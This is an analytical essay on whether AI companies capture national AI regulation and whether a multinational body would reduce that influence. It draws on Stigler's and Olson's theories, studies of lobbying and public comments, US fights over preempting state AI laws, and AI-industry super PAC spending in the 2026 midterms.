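# Regulatory capture of AI policy by national industries, and whether a multinational body would reduce it

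## Regulatory capture and the levels at which AI is governed

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Many people expect it in artificial intelligence. A handful of rich companies build the most capable systems, and nearly all of them are based in the United States or China, whose governments write the rules that matter most to these companies. One suggested remedy is to have a multinational body govern AI, or the chips and data centres it runs on. Such a body is an organisation that several states set up to make, monitor or enforce rules binding on those states. If one country's AI industry has too much influence over that country's rules, would it also have too much influence over rules made by many countries?

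A multinational body might reduce regulatory capture because a company with great influence in Washington would be just another foreign firm to most other member countries. However, those countries may favour companies of their own, and companies that compete for customers can still agree about regulation. Both arguments draw on the theory of regulatory capture, which economists first developed for oil, trucking and railways.

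### What counts as capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually acquired by the industry and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit", rather than imposed mainly to protect the public. Governments have the power to compel, which companies lack, and an industry can use that power to get cash, keep out new competitors, weaken substitutes for its product or fix prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer barriers to entry over cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. His example was US quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive, but refiners would have had to split the cash with every new refinery.

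Stigler's best evidence concerns trucks. By the early 1930s American railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks, and every state limited truck size and weight. Stigler compared 48 states and found looser limits where farms had more trucks, where railway hauls were longer (so that trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were better. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more, a rule better suited to protecting railways from competition than to protecting roads. His three factors explained only about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks, and he conceded that the results of a second test, on occupational licensing, were not robust. His evidence was mostly a correlation between rules and interests, which does not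 prove that the interests produced the rules.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. The term became associated with him anyway, and its meaning has since broadened. In one revision, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that a rule can do good on balance and still favour big established firms. US drug law requires companies to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large firms can bear the cost far more easily than small ones. A testing or licensing rule for AI could likewise be both a sensible precaution and a barrier to newcomers.

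Regulatory capture now also covers rules that are too weak. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, note that most people who discuss capture in AI have in mind Stigler's model, in which incumbents back strict rules to shut out rivals. Their own definition follows the modern academic literature and includes companies lobbying to weaken or block a rule. The 17 policy experts they interviewed worried mainly about missing rules, weak rules, and rules that serve some goals at the expense of others. The possible outcomes of capture they list include a poor federal law that overrides state laws, and a lack of uniform rules that lets companies seek out the most lenient ones. So capture can also affect which level of government makes the rules.

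In 2026 critics brought both charges against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and had circulated a draft federal bill. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and that it could stop states from passing stronger laws. Wilcox (2026), in the partisan column *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, made the other charge, accusing Anthropic of pushing restrictions that would handicap its competitors, especially those that release models for anyone to download and run. The company's head of federal affairs replied that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard, and said the company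 would revise the wording. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that the draft did not set such a standard. None of this shows capture yet, because capture requires a harmful outcome caused by industry influence, and the bill is only a draft.

Capture is a matter of degree. Moss and Carpenter call it weak when influence makes a rule less useful than it could have been, and strong when the rule does the public more harm than good. They suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. A multinational body would therefore have to be compared with a national regulator that is flawed but may still be worth having.

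### Why five companies can outweigh 100 million people

Stigler took his account of who wins from *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $200 million each and benefit 100 million people by $20 each. The companies would lose $1 billion in total and the public would gain $2 billion, so the rule is worth having.

If a lobbying campaign costing $150 million would kill the rule, any one of the five companies would come out ahead by paying for it alone. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". If the campaign cost $300 million, no single company would pay for it, but the five could agree to split the bill, each spending $60 million to save $200 million. Defending the rule might also cost $150 million, which is $1.50 per member of the public, against a benefit of $20 each. But no one person's $1.50 decides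 the outcome, and everyone gets the $20 if the rule survives, whether or not they paid. Each person does best by letting the others pay, so hardly anyone pays, even if nobody is corrupt or foolish.

The companies are a concentrated interest, a small group in which each member gains or loses enough from a policy to pay for influencing it, while the public's interest is diffuse. Small groups do spend on influence despite free riding, though Olson thought they would usually spend less than would serve them best and that the largest member would pay more than its share. He pointed out that 825 of the 1,247 organisations in an index of registered US lobbies around 1950 represented business. He also noted that trade associations tended to be small. Of 421 in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members.

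A serious objection is that large groups contain more people with money, time and anger to spare, and a cause may need only a small fraction of them. Oliver (2014), in *Paradox of Group Size*, observes that women and Black Americans have built much larger movements in the United States than small constituencies have. In the example above, a few thousand people could change the result if the issue mattered far more to them than $20.

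Olson thought the disproportionate power of single industries was limited to matters of special importance to them, such as a tariff or a tax loophole, where they were usually the only organised force. On questions that divided the whole country, they met other organised groups and often lost, as American business did when it failed to stop the growth of social welfare laws and progressive taxation. AI may be moving from the first kind of question to the second. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll from that month's midterm elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. If Olson was right, AI companies' advantage should shrink on prominent questions but survive on details few voters will read, such as the definition of a reportable incident.

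AI companies also know the most about those details. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons to think the industry is especially prone to capture: the technology changes fast, companies understand it better than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the AI companies themselves as a smaller concern. It argues that technology firms have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, though large ones have used existing rules to their advantage. It also argues that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. This seems right, but it addresses only Stigler's version of capture, since companies that don't seek barriers may still lobby for weaker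 rules.

### Who makes the rules now

In the United States, the states have passed most AI-specific laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). National governments control exports, procurement and security, and some, like China's, regulate AI services directly. The US Congress has yet to pass a comprehensive AI law. The European Union's AI Act binds companies that sell into its member states, wherever they are headquartered. International bodies mostly issue principles and reports. Where there is a treaty, such as the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the governments that join enforce it.

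Americans are already arguing about whether states or the federal government should regulate AI, and the industry group prefers the federal government. It favours a single national standard with preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said at a panel that the aim was a consistent rulebook and that conflicting state rules hurt small firms most. That may be true, but a company that expected softer treatment in Washington would also ask for a national standard. This is one reason not to assume that influence weakens at higher levels of government.

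Compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems, is the part of AI best suited to international rules because it is physical and officials can count it. Legislators already use it to decide whom a law covers. A Utah bill that failed in 2026 applied to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations (arithmetic steps), and the leading bill in the US House uses the same threshold (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The chip trade also produces written records. Lau and colleagues describe licensing records showing that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then.

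A single government also struggles to control access to compute, because developers can rent it abroad. Chinese developers got round US chip restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in other countries, and the Commerce Department did not issue an interim rule against this until November 2026. Stigler wrote that it is impossible to regulate only one part of an integrated market, because buyers go elsewhere. He was discussing groups that tried to raise their own pay through state licensing, and he noted that occupations hiring in a national market were unlicensed or only partly licensed. His point complicates the case for a multinational regulator. A body that covered the whole market could enforce safety rules that no single country could, but it could enforce barriers to entry just as widely, so an industry would gain more by capturing it.

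The older literature does not settle whether distance from voters and companies reduces capture. Stigler thought people had more reason to learn about local government than about larger governments, which suggests that an international body would operate with less public attention. But Olson thought interest groups also lost strength when they joined into federations, as local chambers of commerce did in the US Chamber of Commerce. de Melo, Panagariya and Rodrik (1993), in *The new regionalism*, were more hopeful, arguing that regional institutions can make decisions less sensitive to harmful factional interests, especially when governments design them properly, which is an important condition.

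### Three meanings of "less influence"

People who say that a multinational body would reduce industry influence may mean different things. The invented rule described earlier would bring the public $2 billion. If lobbying in the companies' home state, the country where they are based and have most political weight, weakens the rule until it brings only $1.2 billion, the missing $800 million roughly measures the harmful part of their influence. This measure leaves out the true and useful things that companies also tell regulators. The table gives three possible results, in millions of dollars lost to the public, if a multinational body writes the rule for the same 100 million people instead.

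| Who writes the rule, and what happens | Loss due to home-state companies | Loss due to other countries' companies | Total loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Home state alone | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Multinational body: less industry influence overall | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Multinational body: less influence for one country's industry | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Multinational body: same influence, shared among more countries' industries | 300 | 500 | 800 |

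Only the first of the multinational results reduces capture. In the second, the home-state companies lose three quarters of their influence, but the public is worse off because other countries' companies gain more influence than the home-state companies lost. A government that fears American or Chinese dominance could still reasonably prefer this result. The third does not improve the rule, though it might be fairer between countries and would give other industries a say they now lack.

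In all three cases, the home-state industry has lost most of its influence. Counting which companies got their way would show this but would not distinguish the cases. Distinguishing them requires looking at the resulting rule and at whether the companies pushed in the same direction. The table adds the companies' effects together, but the effects of companies that want opposite things may partly cancel out.

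## How to tell capture from ordinary lobbying

The invented example assumes that lobbying cost the public $800 million. In real cases, the cause of a loss is harder to establish. Companies lobby on most bills that affect them, many bills turn out badly, and some of those would have turned out badly without any lobbying. Capture therefore requires both a harmful outcome and industry influence that caused it, so a good law that companies helped to write does not qualify. Wei and colleagues add that the influence must work through a particular mechanism, such as lobbying or hiring officials.

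### A test in four steps

Suppose a bill requires AI companies to report serious incidents within three days, and after months of lobbying the legislature passes it with a limit of 30 days. Someone who suspects capture would need to do four things:

1. State the public interest at stake. Here it might be that officials can warn other developers before the same failure happens to them.
2. Show that the outcome departs from it. If similar failures tend to recur within two weeks, a report after 30 days comes too late.
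3. Show the channel of influence, such as a company memo proposing 30 days, whose wording a legislator's office copied into the bill.
4. Ask what would have happened without the lobbying. The legislature might have chosen 30 days anyway, perhaps because the agency had too few staff to handle faster reports.

Even a great deal of lobbying does not show capture, because the companies may have been right. If engineers need three weeks to find out why a system failed, reports due after three days would be mostly guesswork, and the lobbying improved the law.

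The first step is especially hard in AI policy because people want different things from it. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 distinct goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but the experts differed over goals such as innovation, competitiveness and community empowerment. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggested inferring the public interest from laws that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works when an agency neglects its legal duties, but it works less well for American AI policy because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. Anyone who says that weak AI rules show capture therefore has to defend their own view of what the rules should be.

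### A stricter standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test than Wei and colleagues. They define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly" directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, by the industry's intent and action. Someone claiming capture must give an account of the public interest specific enough for others to show it wrong, then show that policy shifted away from it and that the industry's efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. The 30-day reporting limit would hardly count, because one provision is not a consistent pattern.

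This standard rules out much of the usual evidence for capture. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. He predicted that the commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as a sign that the railways had captured their regulator. As Carpenter and Moss point out, the letter shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected this to happen.

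They are equally critical of arguments that infer capture from who benefits. Once large American textile companies had paid to comply with limits on cotton dust, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist Kip Viscusi concluded that they valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. But the rule could also have lasted because American laws are hard to change, or because the public liked it. Nearly every regulation helps some companies more than others, so a researcher can nearly always find companies that benefited, whether or not there was capture.

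Carpenter and Moss think the now-abolished Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline industry, comes closest to meeting the standard, but even there they find the industry's role hard to prove. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in New Rambler Review, called their definition exceptionally demanding because the public interest is so hard to identify. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real capture, but they believe that people claim it too often. Because almost no case has met the standard, failure to prove capture of AI policy is weak evidence that there is none.

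The fourth step may be a little easier when choosing between national and multinational rules. If the same companies make the same request of two governments and only one agrees, the difference gives some idea of what lobbying can achieve under different institutions. The two governments will also differ in other ways, so the comparison can suggest an answer but rarely prove it.

### How companies reach policymakers

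The third step requires a channel, and Wei and colleagues list 15. Some are direct, such as meeting legislators, hiring their staff or controlling what they know. Others go through universities, journalists, auditors and the public. The researchers conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Most were with American experts from government, research and civil society, and four were with experts at European or British organisations. The table covers six of the channels and gives the number of interviews in which experts raised each one as important or worrying.

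| Mechanism | Interviews | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies tell officials that regulation would cost the United States its AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists invite officials to private dinners and meetings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university laboratories and so shape what they study |
| Information management | 9 | OpenAI disclosed less about its GPT-4 model than about earlier ones |
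| Status | 7 | Politicians adopt the views of a technology executive they want to be seen with |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz promised money to candidates who shared its views on regulation |

Several forms of capture are hard to tell apart from ordinary persuasion. An official who worries about China may have reached that view without help from any company. Academic capture does not require dishonest research, because a company can fund people who already agree with it. One expert recalled being at a conference on the ethics of algorithms with a small group of people who were very critical of corporate influence. When asked, a large share of them said they had at some point had ties to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

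The revolving door, in which people move between government and the companies it regulates, is easier to document. One interviewee said that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. This is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show that any policy changed, so it would satisfy the third step of the test and leave the second and fourth open.

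The counts reflect what informed people were worried about and don't measure how much each mechanism achieved. The interviewer also showed the experts a list of mechanisms before asking which mattered most, which may have suggested some answers. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many were concerned about how much influence companies had.

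Some of the findings are also out of date. Only four experts called donations important, but that was before AI executives and investors began spending heavily on US elections. None of them thought companies were trying to change which bodies make or enforce the rules. By 2026 the industry was campaigning to do this through a federal law that would override state AI laws.

### Counting influence in the news

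Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for influence in news reports. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news about AI regulation, and the team used these discussions and earlier research to list 27 patterns of corporate capture. They then searched 100 articles for these patterns and found 249 instances. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and the evasion of existing laws on matters such as privacy, copyright and competition. Forty-nine of the articles also contained arguments justifying such conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation or is red tape.

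The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100 of its articles as coverage of four events: the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. But only 75 came from a search around those events, and all of these were Reuters reports. The other 25 came from a private forum where researchers had been sharing articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. We therefore can't infer from the study how common lobbying is, even in the news, because the results depend so heavily on who picked the articles.

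The labels involved much judgement. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles and had no pattern in common for 35. They discussed their differences and dropped the labels they could not agree on. This is a reasonable way to work with difficult material, but another team might have reached a rather different total.

A bigger problem with using the 249 instances as evidence of capture is what counts as an instance. A company that breaks copyright law may harm the public without influencing any regulator. An official who repeats an industry argument may sincerely agree with it. Birhane and colleagues say plainly that their results don't show whether any of this conduct changed regulation, yet they also urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their caution about the results is better supported than their call for urgency. Their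 list is most useful as a guide to where to look for capture.

### Who brings evidence to regulators

Companies might use what they know about their own systems to flood an agency with technical material that nobody else can answer. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines one place where this could happen, the written comments that American agencies generally have to invite before they make a rule and often request earlier, while gathering information. The researchers collected 40 proposals and requests for comment on AI from ten federal agencies. After removing duplicates, mass campaigns and attachments of less than two pages, they had 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the results against a sample that people had labelled.

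Businesses cited fewer sources than other organisations. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a comment of the same length from a university or civil society group cited nine or ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual companies, perhaps because companies leave legal arguments to their trade associations.

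Businesses also did not stand out for citing their own work. More than half of all commenters cited themselves at least once, but 38 commenters accounted for 55% of self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. A regulator worried about one-sided evidence would do better to look at particular organisations than to distrust a whole sector.

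Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the fear that companies capture regulators by supplying information. That seems fair as long as the conclusion is limited to public comments. Citation counts don't include what a company knows but doesn't disclose, or unpublished test results, which may be the most valuable thing a company can offer. Companies can also supply information in other ways, including private meetings and testimony to Congress. The researchers also call civil society groups "honest brokers", people who widen the range of options before a regulator. Their data don't establish this, because a group can cite 20 sources in support of a single policy, and the data don't record which policies the comments favoured.

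The study also could not measure whether any comment changed a rule, since many of the proposals have not yet led to one. Research on other subjects is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often mention comments they have rejected, partly to protect themselves in court, so a company's name in the official record is weak evidence that it influenced the rule.

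### Rules that are too strict or too weak

People who accuse AI companies of capture often disagree about whether the companies want strict rules that shut out rivals or weak rules that cost them little. The disagreement matters because the remedies conflict. If a licence exists mainly to shut out competitors, the public may be better off without it, but if companies have made it too easy to get, the public needs a tougher one.

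Carpenter and Moss call the weakening of rules "corrosive capture", and they think it explains most plausible cases of capture in recent decades. In one of their examples, from the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal regulators moved decisions to a higher level of government by ruling that state mortgage laws did not apply to certain banks under federal supervision. An industry that wants weaker rules may therefore welcome a higher authority, which is a reason for caution about a multinational one.

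They also give a reason to expect companies to push for weaker rules more often than for barriers to entry. Lower costs benefit every company in an industry, so all of them can support the same message, whereas a barrier helps some companies and hurts others. This reasoning is weaker for advanced AI than for most industries. A handful of leading developers could agree on a barrier that mostly hurt companies outside the group, although any that release models for others to download and run might object.

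Even so, most of the evidence suggests that AI companies push for weaker rules. Only three of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", since the cost of building a leading model already keeps most newcomers out. The other said developers had no reason to seek protection until they had successful products to protect. Nearly all the arguments Birhane and colleagues found in the news were for fewer, later or voluntary rules. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The forum post *reverse regulatory capture* gives the example of OpenAI, which lobbied the EU not to classify its GPT models as high risk.

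This evidence has gaps. The argument about unsuccessful products made sense in early 2024, but the leading developers now have large businesses to defend. Birhane and colleagues were looking for arguments that excuse companies from regulation, so they could easily have missed a company asking for a rule that would burden its rivals. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does. The company would then have little new to pay for, while its competitors would have to catch up. Anthropic's draft bill could be a case of this or a sincere attempt to raise standards. Finding out would require checking whether Anthropic already complied with each provision, what compliance would cost its rivals and whether the provision would make the public safer. The same questions apply to companies that ask for lighter rules and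 to campaigners for stricter ones. Carpenter and Moss note that activists can also capture a regulator if they care more about a goal such as safety than the public does.

AI companies therefore seem to have pushed mostly for weaker rules up to 2024, but what they have wanted since is less certain. Even companies that want weaker rules can end up protected by barriers that nobody lobbied for. Dean Ball gives an example in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A law that covers every model above a fixed level of computing power or capability may apply only to the largest companies when it passes. As the technology improves, smaller companies will reach the same level, and some may be unable to afford compliance. By Carpenter and Moss's standard this would not be capture, because no company intended it, but it would still protect the largest developers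 from competition.

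## Tracing industry influence on national AI policy

Since 2025, American AI companies have pressed Washington on whether states may regulate AI and which chips American firms may sell to China. On both issues, they have had more success with President Trump than in open votes in Congress.

### The campaign to override state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove this moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast. The margin overstates the opposition, since Ted Cruz, its main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was sure to fail. The vote was still a heavy defeat for the companies and trade groups that wanted preemption.

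President Trump then tried to get part of the same result by executive order. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from some funding in a federal broadband programme. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that a state law like Colorado's is void wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

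Even if EPIC is right, federal pressure can lead a state to change its law. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state rewrote the act before any court ruled. The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026, relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC said it removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

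Colorado's decision to weaken its AI law is the closest case to capture in the fight over preemption. Dropping the testing requirement went against the public interest if testing would have caught harmful systems, and a company's lawsuit is an unusually visible channel of influence. But Governor Polis had signed the original law with stated reservations, and legislators had already postponed it once, so Colorado might well have weakened it without the lawsuit.

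Congress has moved more slowly. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft AI framework that would preempt state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and set terms for their own purchases. At the panel that Keith covered, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to the three-year limit on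 states, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

After the November elections, Trahan changed the central clause. Her new outline proposes "floor preemption", which would override state laws only if they are less protective than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, asked Congress on November 22 to leave states their authority to protect consumers, workers and children.

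As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal statute that overrides state AI laws, and the leading bill would now preserve the stronger state laws. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still need 60 votes to get most bills through the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass.

### Why companies prefer one venue to another

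The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the trade group that wants a single national set of rules, also opposes individual state bills. It opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut at a hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, but he signed it. A favorable federal law would be worth as much to the group as winning in every state, and would spare it dozens of such contests a year.

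Its argument for uniformity has some force. Matt Schruers, the group's chief executive, pointed to laws that require websites to verify visitors' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. A company can't easily comply with both. This supports having Congress settle such conflicts, but it doesn't justify stopping states from acting where no federal rule exists. The group also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group's economist assumed preemption would bring.

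A company's position on a strict federal law that overrides state laws can help show what it wants, since it should accept the law if it mainly wants consistency and oppose it if it mainly wants lighter rules. Floor preemption, where federal law sets a minimum and states can require more, is a weaker test because a company could oppose it solely because requirements would still differ between states.

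The venues also differ in how many people a company has to persuade. The moratorium needed a majority in both chambers, with senators voting in public, while the executive order needed only Trump's signature. He may have signed it out of conviction, since he has opposed AI regulation many other times, and the companies' wish for an order does not show that they caused it.

### Money in the 2026 elections

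Two networks of super PACs took opposite sides on AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wants light rules and federal preemption, while Public First wants stricter safeguards. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The results below come mainly from NDTV Profit, which published them a few days after the vote.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
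| Prominent donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races then undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | About $8 million against | About $15 million for |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not go to elections. The condition limits how this money can be used directly, but a nonprofit that gets money for its other work may find it easier to raise election money elsewhere.

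The two totals add up to $117 million, but *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker's total of only $79 million. The tracker covers House and Senate races. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race, and Public First reported its own total, which may include costs that the tracker leaves out.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future set out to defeat Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI. Bores came second, but Public First had spent almost twice as much supporting him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is hard to call a clear success for the industry. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that the industry's spending had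 made AI a more visible issue for voters. The defeat may have mattered more as a warning to other legislators than as a change in who represents Manhattan.

After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, later said he would not give again.

Leading the Future's allies spent more in South Carolina than on any other competitive general election. Stan counts $4.8 million from two linked super PACs in support of the Republican senator Darline Graham, while NDTV Profit puts the network's spending there at $4.1 million. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

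### What a win rate leaves out

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%. These win rates are very weak evidence of which group had more influence. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates in safe seats, 38 of whom would win without its help, and eight in close races, three of whom would. Even if its spending changes no results, 41 of its 48 candidates (85%) win.

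Crypto groups had already used this approach. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only ten of the 18 competitive races. About half of its spending backed losers. White's *Election results* counts a general-election race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning one way.

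Those numbers are for a crypto group, but Leading the Future followed a similar strategy. Five days before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. Public First's win rate may be lower because it chose harder races.

A Republican who took AI money and lost in 2026 might have lost even without it. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* also points to voters' anger over prices and the war in Iran. Chow (2026) found in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres shaped several important races. This is plausible, but nobody has separated the effect of that opposition from the general swing to the Democrats.

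Election money can also influence policy when the candidate it supports would have won anyway. A legislator in a safe seat may take a donor's call, or avoid a subject that could bring attack advertisements in the next primary. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and crypto groups ran advertisements in Illinois that seldom mentioned their industries and focused mostly on opposing Trump. Voters would have had trouble telling from these advertisements which policy the donors wanted. However, candidates do not always side with the donors who helped them. Byron Donalds, the Florida candidate whom Leading the Future helped, publicly supported state AI regulation that the group's donors oppose.

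In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns against big money in politics, counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that hide their donors. OpenAI and Anthropic are both on its list. The Center says that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. That claim fits the administration's record better than that of Congress, which has so far refused to pass the preemption law the industry wanted.

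### A divided industry and a hostile public

In the earlier example, all five companies facing a costly safety rule wanted to block it. If one of them instead expected to gain more than $150 million from the rule, it could pay for the whole campaign to defend it, and 100 million people would get their $20 each without having to organise. Anthropic and its allies may be doing something like this for AI regulation. In that case, Olson's theory would still explain who pays, but it would no longer predict that the public will lose.

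But the public would depend on that company's idea of a good rule. Both networks draw on technology money and favour the development of AI. Neither has any reason to fund a campaign for rules that would hurt all the leading developers, such as a long halt to training larger models. So the split protects the public mainly on questions that divide the companies.

Voters organised against data centres without either network. Stan reports that they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on election day. People who live beside a proposed data centre worry about its noise and its effect on their electricity bills, and they know their neighbours, so in Olson's terms they are much closer to a concentrated interest than to a diffuse one. Incident-reporting rules do not affect a particular neighbourhood in this way.

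The hostility reaches national politics. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. NDTV Profit reports that Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than the industry's spending. If Olson was right, this will be true for prominent votes but much less so for the details of policy.

Floor preemption is an example of such a detail. Suppose the federal law requires a yearly audit and incident reports within 15 days, while a state requires reports within three days and no audit. Whether the state's law counts as "more protective" depends on how the two are compared. If a court compares the laws as a whole, the state may lose its three-day limit, but if it compares them rule by rule, the state keeps it. A company with good lawyers could gain a great deal from how the federal law words this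 test, and almost no voter would notice.

Companies that want no law at all have a further advantage because a bill must pass both chambers and escape a veto, so they need to block it only once. Leading the Future's spokesman made this point after the election, saying that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

### When companies support a state law

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, before the governor signed it. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's governor negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law, then signed it that December. Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support when it was signed and asked for a federal law. Six months later, a super PAC that OpenAI's president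 had helped fund celebrated the defeat of the act's co-author.

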